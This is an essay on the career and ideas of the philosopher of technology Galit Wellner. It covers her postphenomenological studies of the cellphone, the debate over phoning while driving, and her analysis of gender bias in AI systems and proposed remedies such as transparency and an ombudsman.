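# Galit Wellner: Career and Work of an Israeli Philosopher of Technology

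## From law and the technology industry to a doctorate in philosophy (1985–2014)

Galit Wellner is an Israeli philosopher of technology who teaches at Holon Institute of Technology and Tel Aviv University. She studies how digital devices affect their users and works within postphenomenology, the approach to technology that the American philosopher Don Ihde founded. Her two most cited works, according to the Google Scholar counts in her *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), are a book on cellphones and *Feminist AI*, an article about gender bias in artificial intelligence that she wrote with Tiran Rothman.

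### Work before philosophy

Wellner had given more than forty conference talks and written her first book before she wrote much about AI, and she had a long working life before that. Her own CV is the only record of most of those working years, and it lists job titles and dates with hardly any description. Her education is easier to check because Bar-Ilan University, in *Galit wellner*, confirms both the law degrees and the doctorate.

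The first job Wellner lists is as a programmer in Mamram, the Israeli army's computing unit, in 1985 and 1986. In 1988 she began studying law at Tel Aviv University, where she made the dean's list in her third year and earned an LLB in 1992. She then spent three years in litigation, working on both general and intellectual property cases.

Wellner studied for her master's degree in law (LLM) from 1994 to 1998, and the university approved it in 1999. By then she had left legal practice for technology companies. Her thesis, under Daniel Friedman, dealt with intellectual property and the law of unfair competition, which limits what a business may do to win customers from a rival. She does not say which degree the thesis was for, but it was almost certainly the LLM.

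From 1995 to 2008 she worked in the hi-tech industry, in start-ups and in corporate jobs. Her CV lists the titles of vice president and senior director in international marketing, but not her employers or the dates of each post.

From 2005 to 2009 Wellner sat on two committees of FTTH Council Europe, one for regulation and policy and one for sustainability. FTTH stands for "fibre to the home", an optical cable that runs all the way into the dwelling instead of switching to copper wire for the last stretch. Five companies (Alcatel-Lucent, Cisco, Corning, Emtelle and OFS) created the council in 2004 to promote such networks, according to FTTH Council Europe's *Who we are*, and most of its members either build the networks or make equipment for them. The council had 59 member organisations in spring 2006, according to Lightwave's *FTTH Council Europe extends board, boosts membership* (2006).

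Wellner became vice chair of the Regulatory and Policy Committee in 2007. Lightwave's *FTTH Council Europe elects new president, calls for ten-fold Increase in FTTH* (2007) reports that the council held its assembly in Brussels that April under a new president, Joeri Van Bogaert, and called for a ten-fold increase in the reach of fibre by 2010–2012. Van Bogaert wanted to make sure that decision makers across Europe chose fibre, and the policy committee presumably did much of that lobbying. Wellner then held an elected seat on the board in 2008 and 2009, which a short biography at TU Graz, an Austrian university, also mentions. The directors who joined in 2006 came from member companies, so she may well have represented one too, though she does not say which.

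### A doctorate begun in industry

In the year she became vice chair, Wellner also enrolled for a doctorate in Science, Technology and Society (STS) at Bar-Ilan University. STS uses history, sociology and philosophy to study how technologies and societies shape each other. For about a year she combined the doctorate with her industry job, and she kept her seat at the fibre council until 2009. She received the degree in 2014. CAIS, a German centre for internet research where she later held a fellowship, gives the same dates in *Dr. Galit Wellner*.

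Wellner's two supervisors were Ihde, who taught at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, and Lyat Friedman, who was at Bar-Ilan. Friedman had published on *A Thousand Plateaus*, by the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, and Wellner also drew on the book as a doctoral student.

Her early conference talks suggest that she did not start out as a follower of Ihde. The first, in March 2008, was titled "Sociology of hi technology". In November 2009 she drew on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and the philosopher Judith Butler to ask whether Google makes people stupid. Two months later, in Glasgow, she analyzed the cellphone using the work of Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher of technology. Ihde's approach first appears in a title in November 2010, when she presented "Cellular phone: Post-phenomenological analysis" in Montreal. Titles are weak evidence, but these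 are consistent with her starting from questions about her own industry and settling on a theory later.

In a 2024 interview with Rändi, *Gender Bias in AI. Interview with Philosopher of Technology Galit Wellner*, she gave a reason for staying with postphenomenology. She said AI developers tend to reduce people's experience to the "user interface", the short exchange between a person and a screen, while postphenomenology lets her ask what happens before and after that exchange. She also complained that writers in the humanities often treat technology as either utopia or catastrophe. Both remarks concern AI, but they may also reflect her thirteen years in the technology industry.

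### What Ihde changed

Phenomenology, which Edmund Husserl began in the early twentieth century, is the philosophical study of how people experience things. A phenomenologist considering a coffee cup sets aside its chemistry and describes how it appears to someone: from one side at a time, within reach, and as a thing to drink from. A central term is *intentionality*, which here means that experience is always directed at something, and has little to do with plans or purposes.

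Ihde thought this was a good method but that it dealt poorly with equipment. According to Ritter's *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders* (2024), Ihde adopted the name "postphenomenology" in 1993 for a way of working he had already practised for two decades. He kept phenomenology's attention to the body, which Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty had deepened after Husserl, and its concept of the "lifeworld", the familiar world people live in before they form theories about it. He also kept Husserl's technique of variation, in which the philosopher considers many versions of a thing to find what stays the same.

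He combined these with pragmatism, the American tradition that looks at ideas and things in terms of practice. In Ihde's view, Husserl had started from a mind facing its objects and never quite got beyond it. The pragmatist John Dewey had started from an organism in its environment. Ihde preferred that picture because it leaves no room for a purely private consciousness, since experience always has a body, materials and a culture around it. Ihde's last change was to study particular devices, because he distrusted large statements about Technology as such. His best-known case is the telescope, which altered how people experienced the world even when they weren't looking through one.

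Wellner has explained the prefix in "postphenomenology" in two ways. In *Wall-Window-Screen*, from her doctoral years, Wellner (2011) traces it to a postmodern addition. Ihde added the body that society disciplines and gives meaning to, an idea he took from Michel Foucault, to the living, sensing body that Merleau-Ponty described. In *When AI is Gender-biased*, Wellner (2020) gives a simpler explanation. She says the prefix means that the theory extends phenomenology rather than reversing it, because phenomenologists had said too little about technology, which now stands between people and most of what they experience. The two accounts are compatible, though the later one is easier for a newcomer to follow.

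### The four human-technology relations

Ihde's basic formula is *I–technology–world*. A dash links two terms. An arrow marks intentionality, the direction of a person's attention or action. Brackets show either that two terms work as one or that something has slipped out of attention. In 1990, Ihde moved the arrow and the brackets to describe four relations that people have with devices.

Glasses are the usual example of an **embodiment relation**. The wearer looks through them at the street and stops noticing the lenses, which for the time being belong to the body that does the looking. The formula therefore puts wearer and glasses in one bracket, facing the world together:

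(I – technology) → world

A thermometer works differently. Someone who reads minus five on it through the kitchen window knows that it is cold outside without feeling cold. The person looks *at* the instrument, interprets a number, and learns something about the weather. Ihde calls this a **hermeneutic relation**, after the term for the interpretation of texts, and here the bracket joins the device to the world, since the reading stands in for the thing it measures:

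I → (technology – world)

Wellner cautions that no instrument is neutral, so anyone who relies on one has to allow for its biases when drawing conclusions about the world.

At a cash machine the customer deals with the device itself, answering questions on the screen and waiting for a response. The machine is a partner in an exchange, if a limited one, and Ihde's word for such a partner is "quasi-other". In this **alterity relation** the rest of the world drops out of attention:

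I → technology (– world)

Heating, finally, is something most people forget about while it works. They cook or read in a warm room, and the boiler makes that possible without anyone attending to it, at least until it breaks down. This is a **background relation**:

I → (technology –) world

In all four diagrams, the arrow starts from the "I". Ritter objects that if influence never runs from the technology to the person in the diagrams, the approach studies how people relate to devices and leaves out half of what happens between them. He blames its pragmatist inheritance, which treats a technology as primarily something people use. Wellner had noticed the same thing in 2020 and called the standpoint anthropocentric. The criticism applies more to the notation than to the theory. Postphenomenologists have always held that a device changes its user as well as the user's view of the world, but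 the arrows don't show the effect on the user.

Two more terms recur throughout Wellner's work. *Multistability* is the idea that one technology can have several stable uses and meanings for different people, as a hammer can drive nails, hold down papers or serve as a weapon. *Technological intentionality*, which the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed, is the way a technology directs what people notice, think or do. The term implies that a device's effects go beyond what its designers and users intended, but not that the device is conscious.

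### *Technics and Subjectivity*

Wellner's 150-page dissertation, written in English, is called *Technics and Subjectivity: Case Studies of 21st Century Technologies*. In her summary, she presupposes that contemporary technologies rest on a new paradigm, and argues that tools, machines and digital technologies differ in kind and that each produces a different sort of experience. A hammer, a power loom and a cellphone would be examples of the three. The dissertation focuses on digital technologies, with the cellphone as its case because Wellner regards it as the emblem of everyday life in her time. The cellphone later became the subject of her first book.

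Ihde's four relations classify the ways a person can relate to a device, so a very old device and a very new one can fall under the same heading. A blind person's cane and a hearing aid, for example, are both embodied. Wellner's division classifies the devices themselves, so her claim does not follow from Ihde's relations. If she is right, it matters not only that someone embodies a phone but also that the phone is digital. The cellphone suits the argument well because its owner can talk through it, read a map on it, give it spoken orders and then forget it in a pocket, all within a few minutes.

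Wellner's claim is in some tension with Ihde's advice to stay with particular devices. "Digital technologies" is a very broad class, and one case alone, even a typical one, cannot show how that class differs from two others. But such a broad claim partly answers Ritter's complaint that postphenomenologists do not define technology and seldom justify their choice of device. Novelty is a weak reason for choosing a device, because the newest things may not matter most, and the size of a device's effect is hard to know before anyone has studied it. Wellner at least chose the cellphone because it was everywhere and represented a wider class of technology. Her choice is still open to a harsher criticism, which Ritter quotes from the philosopher Pieter Lemmens, of a "myopic fascination" with the latest consumer goods.

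Her method offers some protection against that charge. *Wall-Window-Screen*, which she wrote as part of the doctorate, applies Ihde's version of variation to history. She compares cellphones that companies had sold, rather than imagined ones, from handsets for voice calls to phones that sense their surroundings, and looks for features that persist. Ihde called such features invariants and expected to find several in any technology. Wellner compiled a table of the screens on Nokia's popular handsets, year by year, from 84 by 48 pixels on most of the 1997 models to 640 by 360 on several 2010 models. She also quotes an industry analyst's forecast from 1998 that users would demand larger screens. Philosophers do not often argue from product specifications, and her use of them may reflect her earlier career as a marketing executive.

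The word "subjectivity" in the dissertation's title is a little surprising, because in the same article Wellner describes postphenomenology as replacing subjectivity with embodiment. The two are compatible if "subjectivity" means what a person becomes through living with a device. A year after she finished, Robert Rosenberger and Verbeek described the school's task in similar terms, as showing how a particular "world" and a particular "subject" take shape around a technology.

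She presented the threefold division to the Israeli Philosophy Association in Haifa in February 2012 as "Tool-Machine-Digital", and returned to it in a 2019 Hebrew chapter on the passage from tools to machines and from machines to digital technologies. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Need to Redefine Human Traits*, Wellner (2024) is more specific about the difference. She argues that industrial technologies mainly concern embodiment, whereas digital ones such as AI also transform people's mental capacities.

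## The cellphone studies and the circle around Don Ihde (2009–2025)

Wellner developed her main ideas about the cellphone within about eighteen months. Going by the talks listed in her CV, she described the phone as a "memory prosthesis" in Jerusalem in May 2010 and as a wall and window there a year later. In November 2011, in Cleveland, she described it as having a "quasi-face". Each idea later had its own chapter in her first book.

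### The wall and the window

*Wall-Window-Screen*, Wellner's 2011 article, divides the cellphone's history into four stages. In the first, phones were for voice and needed only one line of display to show who was calling. The second stage was text, which included calendar entries and address books as well as messages. The third was multimedia on a palm-sized colour screen, as on the iPhone. In the fourth, the phone senses its surroundings through its camera and GPS. Wellner's example is an app that showed tourists in San Francisco how the buildings in front of them had looked a hundred years before.

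To find what the four stages have in common, she borrows a story from Rich Ling, who studies the social effects of mobile phones. A plumber came to Ling's home to fix a leaking tap. He walked in talking on his cellphone and started work without a word to Ling. In Wellner's terms, the phone puts a wall between the plumber and the house, and opens a window onto the place where the other speaker is.

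People usually think of distraction as a single scale, on which any attention the plumber gives his caller is lost to the house. Wellner uses two axes. The thickness of the wall shows how far someone shuts out the physical surroundings, and the size of the window shows how much attention goes to a remote or virtual space. The two can vary separately:

| Situation | Wall | Window |
|---|---|---|
| The plumber on his call | Thick | Open |
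| Deleting old text messages | Thick | Closed |
| Taking a call while carrying on with something else | Thin | Fairly small |
| Viewing a street through an augmented reality app | Thin and transparent | Depends on how much information the app adds |

The second row is the best reason for having two axes. Someone clearing out old messages has stopped noticing the room but isn't mentally anywhere else, and a single scale can't represent that state. The third row draws on Sadie Plant, who found that people taking a call in public may move to a quiet spot, stay where they are but stop what they were doing, or carry on with it while they talk.

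The user builds the wall around the phone's window by turning away, putting in earphones or taking on the expression of someone on a call. Other people may not see the wall, so a caller on a train can feel private while everyone nearby has to listen. The wall can also shift power a little, since a student who texts in class puts part of their attention out of the teacher's reach.

In the article, Wellner answers a critic, Ingrid Richardson, who studies mobile media and the body. Richardson had argued that phone users are always among other objects and so are never cut off from them, and that they usually look at the screen only for moments. Wellner replies that walls vary. A texting student may return to the class within seconds, while a game can hold someone for over an hour. This is a fair answer, but if a wall can have any thickness and last for any length of time, it is hard to think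 of an observation that would count against the model. Wellner doesn't offer a way to measure either axis, so the model is more useful for describing situations than for predicting them.

The model also covers much besides cellphones. Wellner applies it to novels, television and video games, as well as to a history lesson and a carpenter who daydreams while hammering. The model can still be right, because an invariant must be present in every cellphone but may also appear elsewhere. But this leaves open what is special about the phone. Part of her answer is that daydreams come and go, while media produce the effect whenever someone switches them on. She also contrasts the phone, which separates people from their surroundings wherever they are, with the hammer, which ties its user to the workshop.

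### What the Nokia screens show

Wellner wanted to explain why the cellphone's screen kept growing, since a telephone doesn't need a screen to carry a voice. In her table of Nokia handsets, the largest screens of 2010 have about 57 times as many pixels as the smallest of 1997. The Communicator was an early exception, with 640 by 200 pixels in 1997, but it weighed almost 400 grams, while the iPhone weighed less than 140. Wellner treats it as a sign of what was to come. She also found the sound of her own early iPhone worse than its picture, which she calls a victory of the visual over the auditory.

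Wellner infers that a bigger and better screen strengthens both the wall and the window, because it offers more to look at and more potential for isolation. The table supports only part of this, because it gives pixel counts, which measure detail rather than physical size, and its data for 2010 are partial. Of the twenty handsets it lists for that year, five still had 128 by 160 pixels or fewer, so Nokia's range had widened as well as moved upwards. The table also doesn't measure how isolated people felt, for which Wellner relies on her descriptions of people using phones.

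### The quasi-face

In *The quasi-face of the cell phone* (2014), Wellner returned to the question of why a cellphone has a screen and gave a different answer. The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas had made the human face central to his account of how people encounter one another. Wellner applied this idea to Ihde's alterity relation, the kind people have with a cash machine. She argued that if the device is a quasi-other, the screen is its quasi-face.

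She criticizes Heidegger for making the hand the main point of contact between people and things. His account suits his famous example of a hammer in use, but it fits a television or a refrigerator with a screen rather badly, because people mostly look at these devices to find out what the devices are doing.

The comparison is difficult because Levinas's face is above all an ethical idea. Another person's face makes a demand on whoever sees it, but a phone's screen does not. Wellner relies on the word "quasi" to account for this whole difference. The comparison still works as a description of where people look when they use a device. The article is her most cited on the cellphone, with 60 citations on Google Scholar.

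### Talking while driving

In 2011 Wellner mentioned talking on the phone while driving as a case where the remote space becomes hazardous, citing the American philosopher Robert Rosenberger. Three years later she edited a double issue of the journal *Techné* on the subject, titled "Celling While Driving", and disagreed with Rosenberger.

In *Multi-Attention and the Horcrux Logic*, Wellner (2014) argues that attention can have several objects at once, which she calls "multi-attention". According to her, philosophers have described attention either as picking out a figure from its background or as a searchlight sweeping over a surface. Both descriptions allow it only one object at a time. She bases her argument on the experiences of pilots, parents and drivers. A pilot, for instance, watches the sky and the instruments while listening to air traffic control. The title refers to the Horcruxes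 in the Harry Potter novels, objects that each hold a piece of a wizard's soul, presumably because attention can also be in several places.

In 2024, Wellner wrote that she had "unfashionably" supported the drivers who phone anyway. She argues from both everyday life and history. Someone crossing a busy street watches for holes in the road, tries to catch a driver's eye, keeps clear of e-scooters and may also be thinking about family matters. Each can get a different amount of attention. A commuter absorbed in the headlines almost always notices when the train is nearing their station. If this division of attention is normal, she argues, nobody can assume that a driver who listens to a caller has stopped attending to the road.

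The historical part draws on the art historian Jonathan Crary, who traced the idea of distraction as a problem to the last quarter of the nineteenth century, when factory workers had to stay alert beside monotonous machines for long hours. The same worry then spread to schools. Wellner extends this history to the cinema, which kept audiences looking at one bright screen, and to radio and television, which let people scan from station to station. She thinks the negative view of divided attention in the debate about phones and driving comes from the factory.

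In the same issue, Rosenberger called for stricter rules on hands-free phones as well as handheld ones in *The Phenomenological Case for Stricter Regulation of Cell Phones and Driving* (2014). He argues that years of phone conversation teach people perceptual habits that pull their awareness away from the road and are hard to break. Van Den Eede replied to both of them in *On the (In)compatibility of Driving and Phoning* (2014). He thought they had concentrated on what the human organism can and cannot do, and he experimented with considering the matter from the side of the technologies.

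Rosenberger has the stronger case on the practical question. He can accept that people attend to several things at once, as Wellner's examples show. The legal question is whether a driver on the phone still brakes in time, and describing the experience cannot settle that, because a driver could feel fully aware of the road and still react late. Rosenberger's account is at least consistent with the experimental research on driver distraction. The history of the word "distraction" may explain why people disapprove of drivers who use the phone, but they could still be right to disapprove.

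In *The experiential niche*, Rosenberger (2019) later examined the comparison between talking to a passenger and talking on a smartphone, which matters to Wellner's side. He argues that the car is a built environment that organizes a driver's experience, and that seeing it this way shows crucial differences between the two conversations, though he still wants regulation.

Wellner also kept her view. In 2017 she lectured on whether phoning while driving is dangerous and promised "surprising answers". In a 2021 lecture, "Mothers vs. Pilots", she discussed how gender shapes people's views of multi-attention. By then she preferred the plural "multi-attentions", after the feminist theorist Donna Haraway's use of "knowledges". In 2025 she co-wrote a manifesto against the attention economy, which had more than fifty authors.

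### *A Postphenomenological Inquiry of Cell Phones*

Lexington Books published *A Postphenomenological Inquiry of Cell Phones* (Wellner, 2015) on 11 November 2015, though Wellner's CV gives the copyright year, 2016. The 182-page book closely follows the method of the 2011 article. The first part goes through the four historical stages, with titles such as "Talking Heads" and "Texting-at-Hand". After an interlude on the "I", technology and the world, the second part discusses three invariants: the wall-window-screen, the quasi-face and the memory prosthesis. The summary, "Becoming-Mobile", takes its vocabulary from Deleuze and Guattari.

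Wellner begins the book by asking why the announcement of a new phone excites people, and why most people go home for a forgotten phone when few would go back for a wallet. She addresses the first question with the term "histories of the future", which she had already used as the title of a talk in 2012. The term probably refers to the way each generation of phones comes with expectations about the next, as in the 1998 forecast of larger screens that she had quoted in her article.

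"Memory prosthesis" deals with the second puzzle. Wellner (2018), in *From Cellphones to Machine Learning*, explains that scholars usually analyze writing as communication, although people also write to remind themselves of things. The cellphone similarly began as a way of talking to others and became a record of what its owner sees, hears, reads and thinks. Someone who leaves it at home therefore leaves behind part of their memory, while a wallet holds mostly money and cards.

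The book may well be the first book-length treatment of the cellphone in Ihde's tradition. The publisher's claim that it is the first philosophical analysis of the cellphone's roles in everyday life is too strong, because the Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris, whom Wellner cites in her 2011 article, wrote on the "ontology" of the mobile phone in 2005.

The book received few reviews, and the publisher quotes selected favorable passages from two. The reviewer in *Mobile Media & Communication* called it "robust and layered" and counted only six women in its bibliography who had contributed to phenomenology or postphenomenology. In the history of technology journal *Icon*, Wulff (2016) praised a "technologically well-informed account" in a three-page review also titled *A Postphenomenological Inquiry of Cell Phones*. He counted three steps of development in the book instead of four, possibly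 because the sensing phone still seemed to belong to the future. The Danish scholar Cathrine Hasse, who recommended the book on its jacket, counted four. By May 2026, the book had 138 citations on Google Scholar.

### In Ihde's circle

Postphenomenologists are a small international group who meet at the same conferences and edit one another's work. Wellner lists a talk at "Ihdefest", at the State University of New York in May 2012, as her first event devoted to Ihde. In 2014 she brought him to Jerusalem for a workshop she organized at the Bezalel Academy of Arts and Design. In 2015 she edited a second special issue of *Techné*, on "techno-anthropology", with Kathrin Otrel-Cass and Lars Botin of Aalborg University, who had also spoken at the workshop.

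Besides Van Den Eede, the contributors to the journal issue on driving included Wellner's supervisor Lyat Friedman and the American media scholar Stacey Irwin. In *Technological Reciprocity with a Cell Phone*, Irwin (2014) described how a driver on the phone takes in the bumps in the road, the bug on the windshield and the voice on the line. The issue led to a longer collaboration, and in 2017 Van Den Eede, Irwin and Wellner edited *Postphenomenology and Media*.

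That book's subtitle, *Essays on Human-Media-World Relations*, puts "media" where Ihde's formula has "technology". Wellner had been moving toward the concept of media since 2011, when she called the cellphone "new new media". She meant that the phone adds information to the reality around its user, whereas traditional media represent reality and computers produce virtual reality. Her own chapter in the book is about algorithms that write.

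She also worked on the school's vocabulary. Her 2020 chapter on multistability, subtitled "Turning multistability into a multistable concept", grew out of a talk she gave in Denver in 2015. Ihde first used the term for drawings such as the Necker cube, a flat figure that a viewer can see as a box facing either of two ways or, with more effort, as a gem or a headless robot. By 2024, when Rosenberger used it in *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology*, it covered a device's uses and meanings, the settings the device fits into, and the separate lines along which it may develop. The term also implies limits, since a pen can be used to write or stab but not to do just anything. A word used in so many senses can hide disagreements, so Wellner had good reason to ask how many concepts it contained.

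The same chapter by Rosenberger names Wellner's cellphone book and *Postphenomenology and Media* among the works that build on Ihde. This carries some weight because Rosenberger had opposed her most directly. In 2024 he and Wellner received a grant of 40,000 shekels from her institute for a project called "Postphenomenology 2.0".

By then she also held positions with some influence over the field. She has been associate editor for postphenomenology at the *Journal of Human-Technology Relations* since 2021. In 2023 the members of the Society for Philosophy and Technology elected her to its board, and that June she organized a panel on postphenomenology and feminism at its Tokyo conference. These roles are taken from her own CV, though published work confirms much of the collaboration.

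After Ihde's death, Wellner spoke at the memorial conference at Stony Brook in November 2024, tracing a route from his idea of imagination to creativity in AI. She was then first author of "Animal technics: A tribute to Don Ihde", which appeared in *Philosophy & Technology* on 11 December 2025. Her fourteen co-authors included Rosenberger, Verbeek, Hasse, Irwin and Botin. She had worked on the subject for a decade, giving a talk called "Do animals have technologies?" in Dundee in 2015 and publishing an article under the same title in 2017.

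### Ihde in Hebrew

Wellner had fewer colleagues in Israel and had to do more to introduce postphenomenology there. In January 2016 she gave a lecture, "What is post-phenomenology?", at the Tel Aviv Museum of Art. Later that year Resling published her Hebrew translation of Ihde's *Postphenomenology and Technoscience*, which consists of four lectures he gave at Peking University. The translation's academic editor was Friedman, who, like Ihde, was also involved in Wellner's dissertation.

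Ori Freiman reviewed the translation in *Haaretz* that October. He published a fuller version as *חגיגה עברית בפילוסופיה של הטכנולוגיה* ("A Hebrew celebration in the philosophy of technology") (Freiman, 2016). He called the translation a founding event, because philosophy is seldom translated into Hebrew and philosophy of technology even less often. He also credited Wellner's research with introducing the discipline to Israeli universities. Freiman was then a doctoral student in the programme where Wellner had taken her own degree, and he described the local community as a handful of researchers, so his praise came from within a small academic circle.

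Freiman notes that in translating the book, Wellner had to choose between existing Hebrew versions of the texts Ihde quotes, and sometimes had to translate them herself. She explained terms that make sense only to someone who knows their history, and printed the foreign originals beside the Hebrew, even for fairly trivial words. Freiman thought her introduction, which surveys the philosophy of technology, the philosophy of science and STS, could stand alone as a pioneering text in Hebrew. Readers probably needed it, since he found Ihde's book brilliant but not an orderly introduction, and some of its arguments hard to follow on one reading.

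Freiman also reported objections to the school itself. Critics say it arrived late at insights others already had, and that its jargon needs translating before philosophers of science can use it. They also object to Ihde's merging of science and technology into "technoscience", since people made stone tools long before there was science, and inventors built the thermometer using a theory of heat that turned out to be false. Freiman answers part of this by noting that postphenomenologists count some very old devices, such as Mesopotamian calendars, as scientific. He does not answer the complaint that the approach has no ethical "teeth", meaning no agreed framework for judging a technology to be bad. The complaint is reasonable for the cellphone studies, which describe how people live with phones but, apart from the argument about driving, seldom address what anyone should do about them.

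Few research students have followed Wellner into the field so far. At Bezalel, she supervised a master's thesis on the postphenomenology of the saw, completed in 2022, and a final project on whether an online game could do without a narrative. Since 2023 she has supervised one doctoral student at Bar-Ilan, who is writing about an intelligent 3D printer.

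## How she came to write about AI: algorithms that write, gender bias and imagination (2017–2024)

Wellner told Rändi in 2024 that she moved from cellphones to AI through translation and autocomplete, which are especially useful on small devices. Hebrew marks gender in verbs, nouns and adjectives, so a woman and a man write "I am a teacher" differently. WhatsApp prompted her to change sentences from the feminine to the masculine form even when the feminine was correct.

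Wellner had already published the example four years earlier in *When AI is Gender-biased*, where she says that auto-correct sometimes changed her messages to female friends into the masculine. The phone's keyboard may have made the changes, since messaging apps usually leave spelling to it. This doesn't weaken her point about gender, but it matters for one of her remedies, which is for users to complain to the company responsible.

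In the interview, Wellner did not mention that her first two chapters on algorithms, from 2017 and 2018, were about writing. The earliest talk on gender and AI in her CV is from October 2018, in Vienna. She was already interested in gender by then, and in 2017 had published a chapter on feminist technology design with Diane Michelfelder and Heather Wiltse.

### When software writes

Wellner's 2017 chapter in *Postphenomenology and Media* describes a shift from Ihde's hermeneutic relations, in which a person reads a device such as a thermometer, to "writing relations". A printed newspaper still fits Ihde's account because a journalist chose the words. A translation program generates the words itself, so its reader is interpreting a text that no person wrote, and can't check it without knowing the original language.

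Autocomplete also makes the writer partly an editor. The software proposes the next words, the person accepts or rejects them, and the message goes out under the person's name. The 2018 chapter *From Cellphones to Machine Learning* calls this "a shift in the role of the user" in its subtitle. Cellphones used to store what their owners wrote, but newer software also produces text.

Wellner later put this more strongly in her chapter for *Phenomenology and the Philosophy of Technology*, edited by de Boer and Zwier (2024). She writes that in the age of AI the technological system imposes meaning on people, who no longer produce it freely. One of her examples is fake news that bots repeat in different forms. The word "imposes" describes autocomplete less well than it describes a translation the reader can't check, because a user can decline autocomplete's suggestions.

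### From "world" to "dataset"

By September 2019, when she gave a talk on it in New Orleans, Wellner had revised Ihde's formula *I–technology–world* to *I–algorithm–dataset*. She narrows "technology" to the algorithm because that is the part that analyzes and decides. A face recognition gate also has a camera, but the algorithm determines who gets in. She replaces "world" with "dataset" because an AI system works on its surroundings only through data that depict them.

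In *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation*, Wellner (2024) explains that such a system relies on the assumption that its dataset accurately represents the real world. She doubts this in a footnote because a growing share of the data comes from other AI systems, so datasets are at best statistical models of the world.

That doubt also points to a weakness in the formula. To call a system biased, one has to compare its output with something outside the dataset, as Wellner herself does. She objects that Google Translate turned "I am a teacher" into the masculine although most teachers in Israel are women. She also cites AlgorithmWatch, a German group that investigates automated systems, on a dataset for translating between French and English. Female ministers and members of parliament appeared in it five times less often than male ones, when women made up half of France's ministers and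 two in five of its members of parliament. The new formula describes what the software works on, but both criticisms depend on the "world" it leaves out, so a full account of bias needs a fourth term.

### Where the bias comes from

In *Feminist AI* (2020), Wellner and Rothman ask whether gender bias comes from the training data or from the algorithm. The best-known case for the data is a 2017 study by the computer scientists Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan. They measured which words appear near each other in text from the web, and found that women's names tended to appear near words for family and the arts, and men's names near words for careers, mathematics and science. On this view, the algorithm is neutral and reproduces the language it was given.

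Wellner and Rothman thought this explanation was too narrow. Wellner drew on James Zou and Londa Schiebinger, who pointed out that a program built to maximize overall accuracy will do best on the group with the most examples. If its output then returns to the system as new data, a small imbalance can grow.

Her most useful evidence comes from two studies that disagree about why men and women see different job advertisements. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that women saw fewer advertisements for jobs in science and technology. They attributed this to price, because women control much household spending and other advertisers bid more to reach them. Muhammad Ali and his colleagues then ran their own advertisements on Facebook, all with the same target audience. Men made up over 90% of those who saw the ones for lumber jobs, and women made up over 65% of those who saw the ones for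 janitors. Ali and his colleagues concluded that competition between advertisers couldn't fully explain the gap, which makes the delivery algorithm a likely cause.

Wellner concludes that it makes no difference to users where the bias lies. The harm to them is the same, but anyone trying to repair the system has to know what to change. Wellner needs the distinction too, because she sorts her remedies by whether they act on the dataset, the algorithm or the human user.

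Some of her cases involve neither data nor algorithms in any obvious way. On eBay, women received 80 cents for every dollar men received for identical new products, but the buyers made the bids. Another is the Apple credit card, which gave Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak a limit ten times his wife's, although they held all their assets jointly. New York's financial regulator investigated the card and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

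### The remedies

*Feminist AI* reviewed four kinds of remedy: leaving gender out of the data, making the system's reasoning visible, designing unbiased algorithms, and involving people. Wellner (2022) had added a fifth, "machine education", by the time of *Some Policy Recommendations to Fight Gender and Racial Biases in AI*.

She considers removing gender from the data the weakest solution, because an algorithm can infer it from other details. When developers left out race, for example, a system used people's addresses instead, so neighbourhoods became a proxy for the race of most of their residents. Ray Fisman and Michael Luca suggested a milder version, in which rental platforms would show a host's photograph only after the guest had booked. Wellner replies that this only postpones the risk.

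The remedy is even less suitable for language models, which learn from ordinary text, because gender is part of Hebrew grammar and cannot be removed from the language. It would not have helped Wellner with WhatsApp either, since she wanted the software to take into account that a woman was writing. She makes the same complaint about Google Translate, which did not use her gender even when she was logged in, although Google's advertising system did.

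Transparency is one of the two remedies she develops into policy. She wants developers to disclose where their data came from and what they counted as success, rather than publish the code, which is unlikely to reveal a bias. Her example, from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, is a system that ranked teachers by their pupils' grades. It led to constant layoffs in the lowest-ranking schools, however well the teachers had taught, and private schools eventually hired the laid-off teachers.

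The main obstacle is trade secrecy. Wellner takes a solution from SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI whose stakeholder board she had joined in 2020. An AI regulator could examine algorithms and datasets in confidence, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with information about drugs. A drug company tells the FDA how it developed a drug, and the agency judges on behalf of patients whether the drug is safe and works.

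The comparison works better in one respect than she claims. Regulators can approve a drug without fully understanding how it works if its trials are good, so an AI regulator could likewise test a model's answers without being able to explain them. This would help with language models, whose developers often can't say why a model gave a particular answer. But a drug stays the same after approval and treats named conditions, while developers revise language models every few months and people use them for almost anything. A single approval would therefore soon be out of date.

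Anti-bias algorithms are the third remedy. Developers decide in advance which bias to avoid, or mark attributes such as gender as sensitive and stop the system from depending on them. Wellner objects that this mostly happens after a system in use has done harm. Her example is Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests text for emails. When a user typed "I am meeting an investor next week", it offered "Do you want to meet him?" but never "her". Google explained that most investors are men, and stopped the feature from making suggestions that involved gender. Wellner asks why the company didn't change the algorithm or offer both pronouns.

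More accurate data would fix the French dataset, which misdescribed parliament, but it would not fix the Gmail case. Google may well have been right about investors, and the objection to "him" is about fairness.

In 2024 she told Rändi that computer scientists now study this remedy as "the alignment problem", the problem of making AI systems act on the goals and values people intend. The two overlap, but alignment is much broader than bias, and a system could follow its developer's intentions perfectly and still discriminate if those intentions were biased.

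Her other policy proposal is human involvement through an ombudsman, an independent official who could demand a coherent answer from a company within a reasonable time. People who notice a bias often get only an automatic reply, and going to court is slow and expensive. The ombudsman could work for the government, or every company above a certain size could have one. Wellner took the idea from public administration. Bureaucracies, like algorithms, apply general rules because people distrust individual judgment, and democracies introduced ombudsmen to deal with the injustices that result.

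This is her most practical proposal, but it depends on users noticing the bias. Wellner could see WhatsApp's correction on her screen, but the women whom Amazon's experimental recruiting software marked down didn't know why they had been rejected, so they would have had nothing to report. The official would therefore need the power to open investigations without a complaint, which Wellner allows for only in some cases. One of her reasons for involving people is also outdated. She wrote in 2022 that algorithms can't refer to abstract ideas such as gender, but current language models can discuss gender and often point out a stereotype when asked. The better reason to involve people now is that they can be held responsible.

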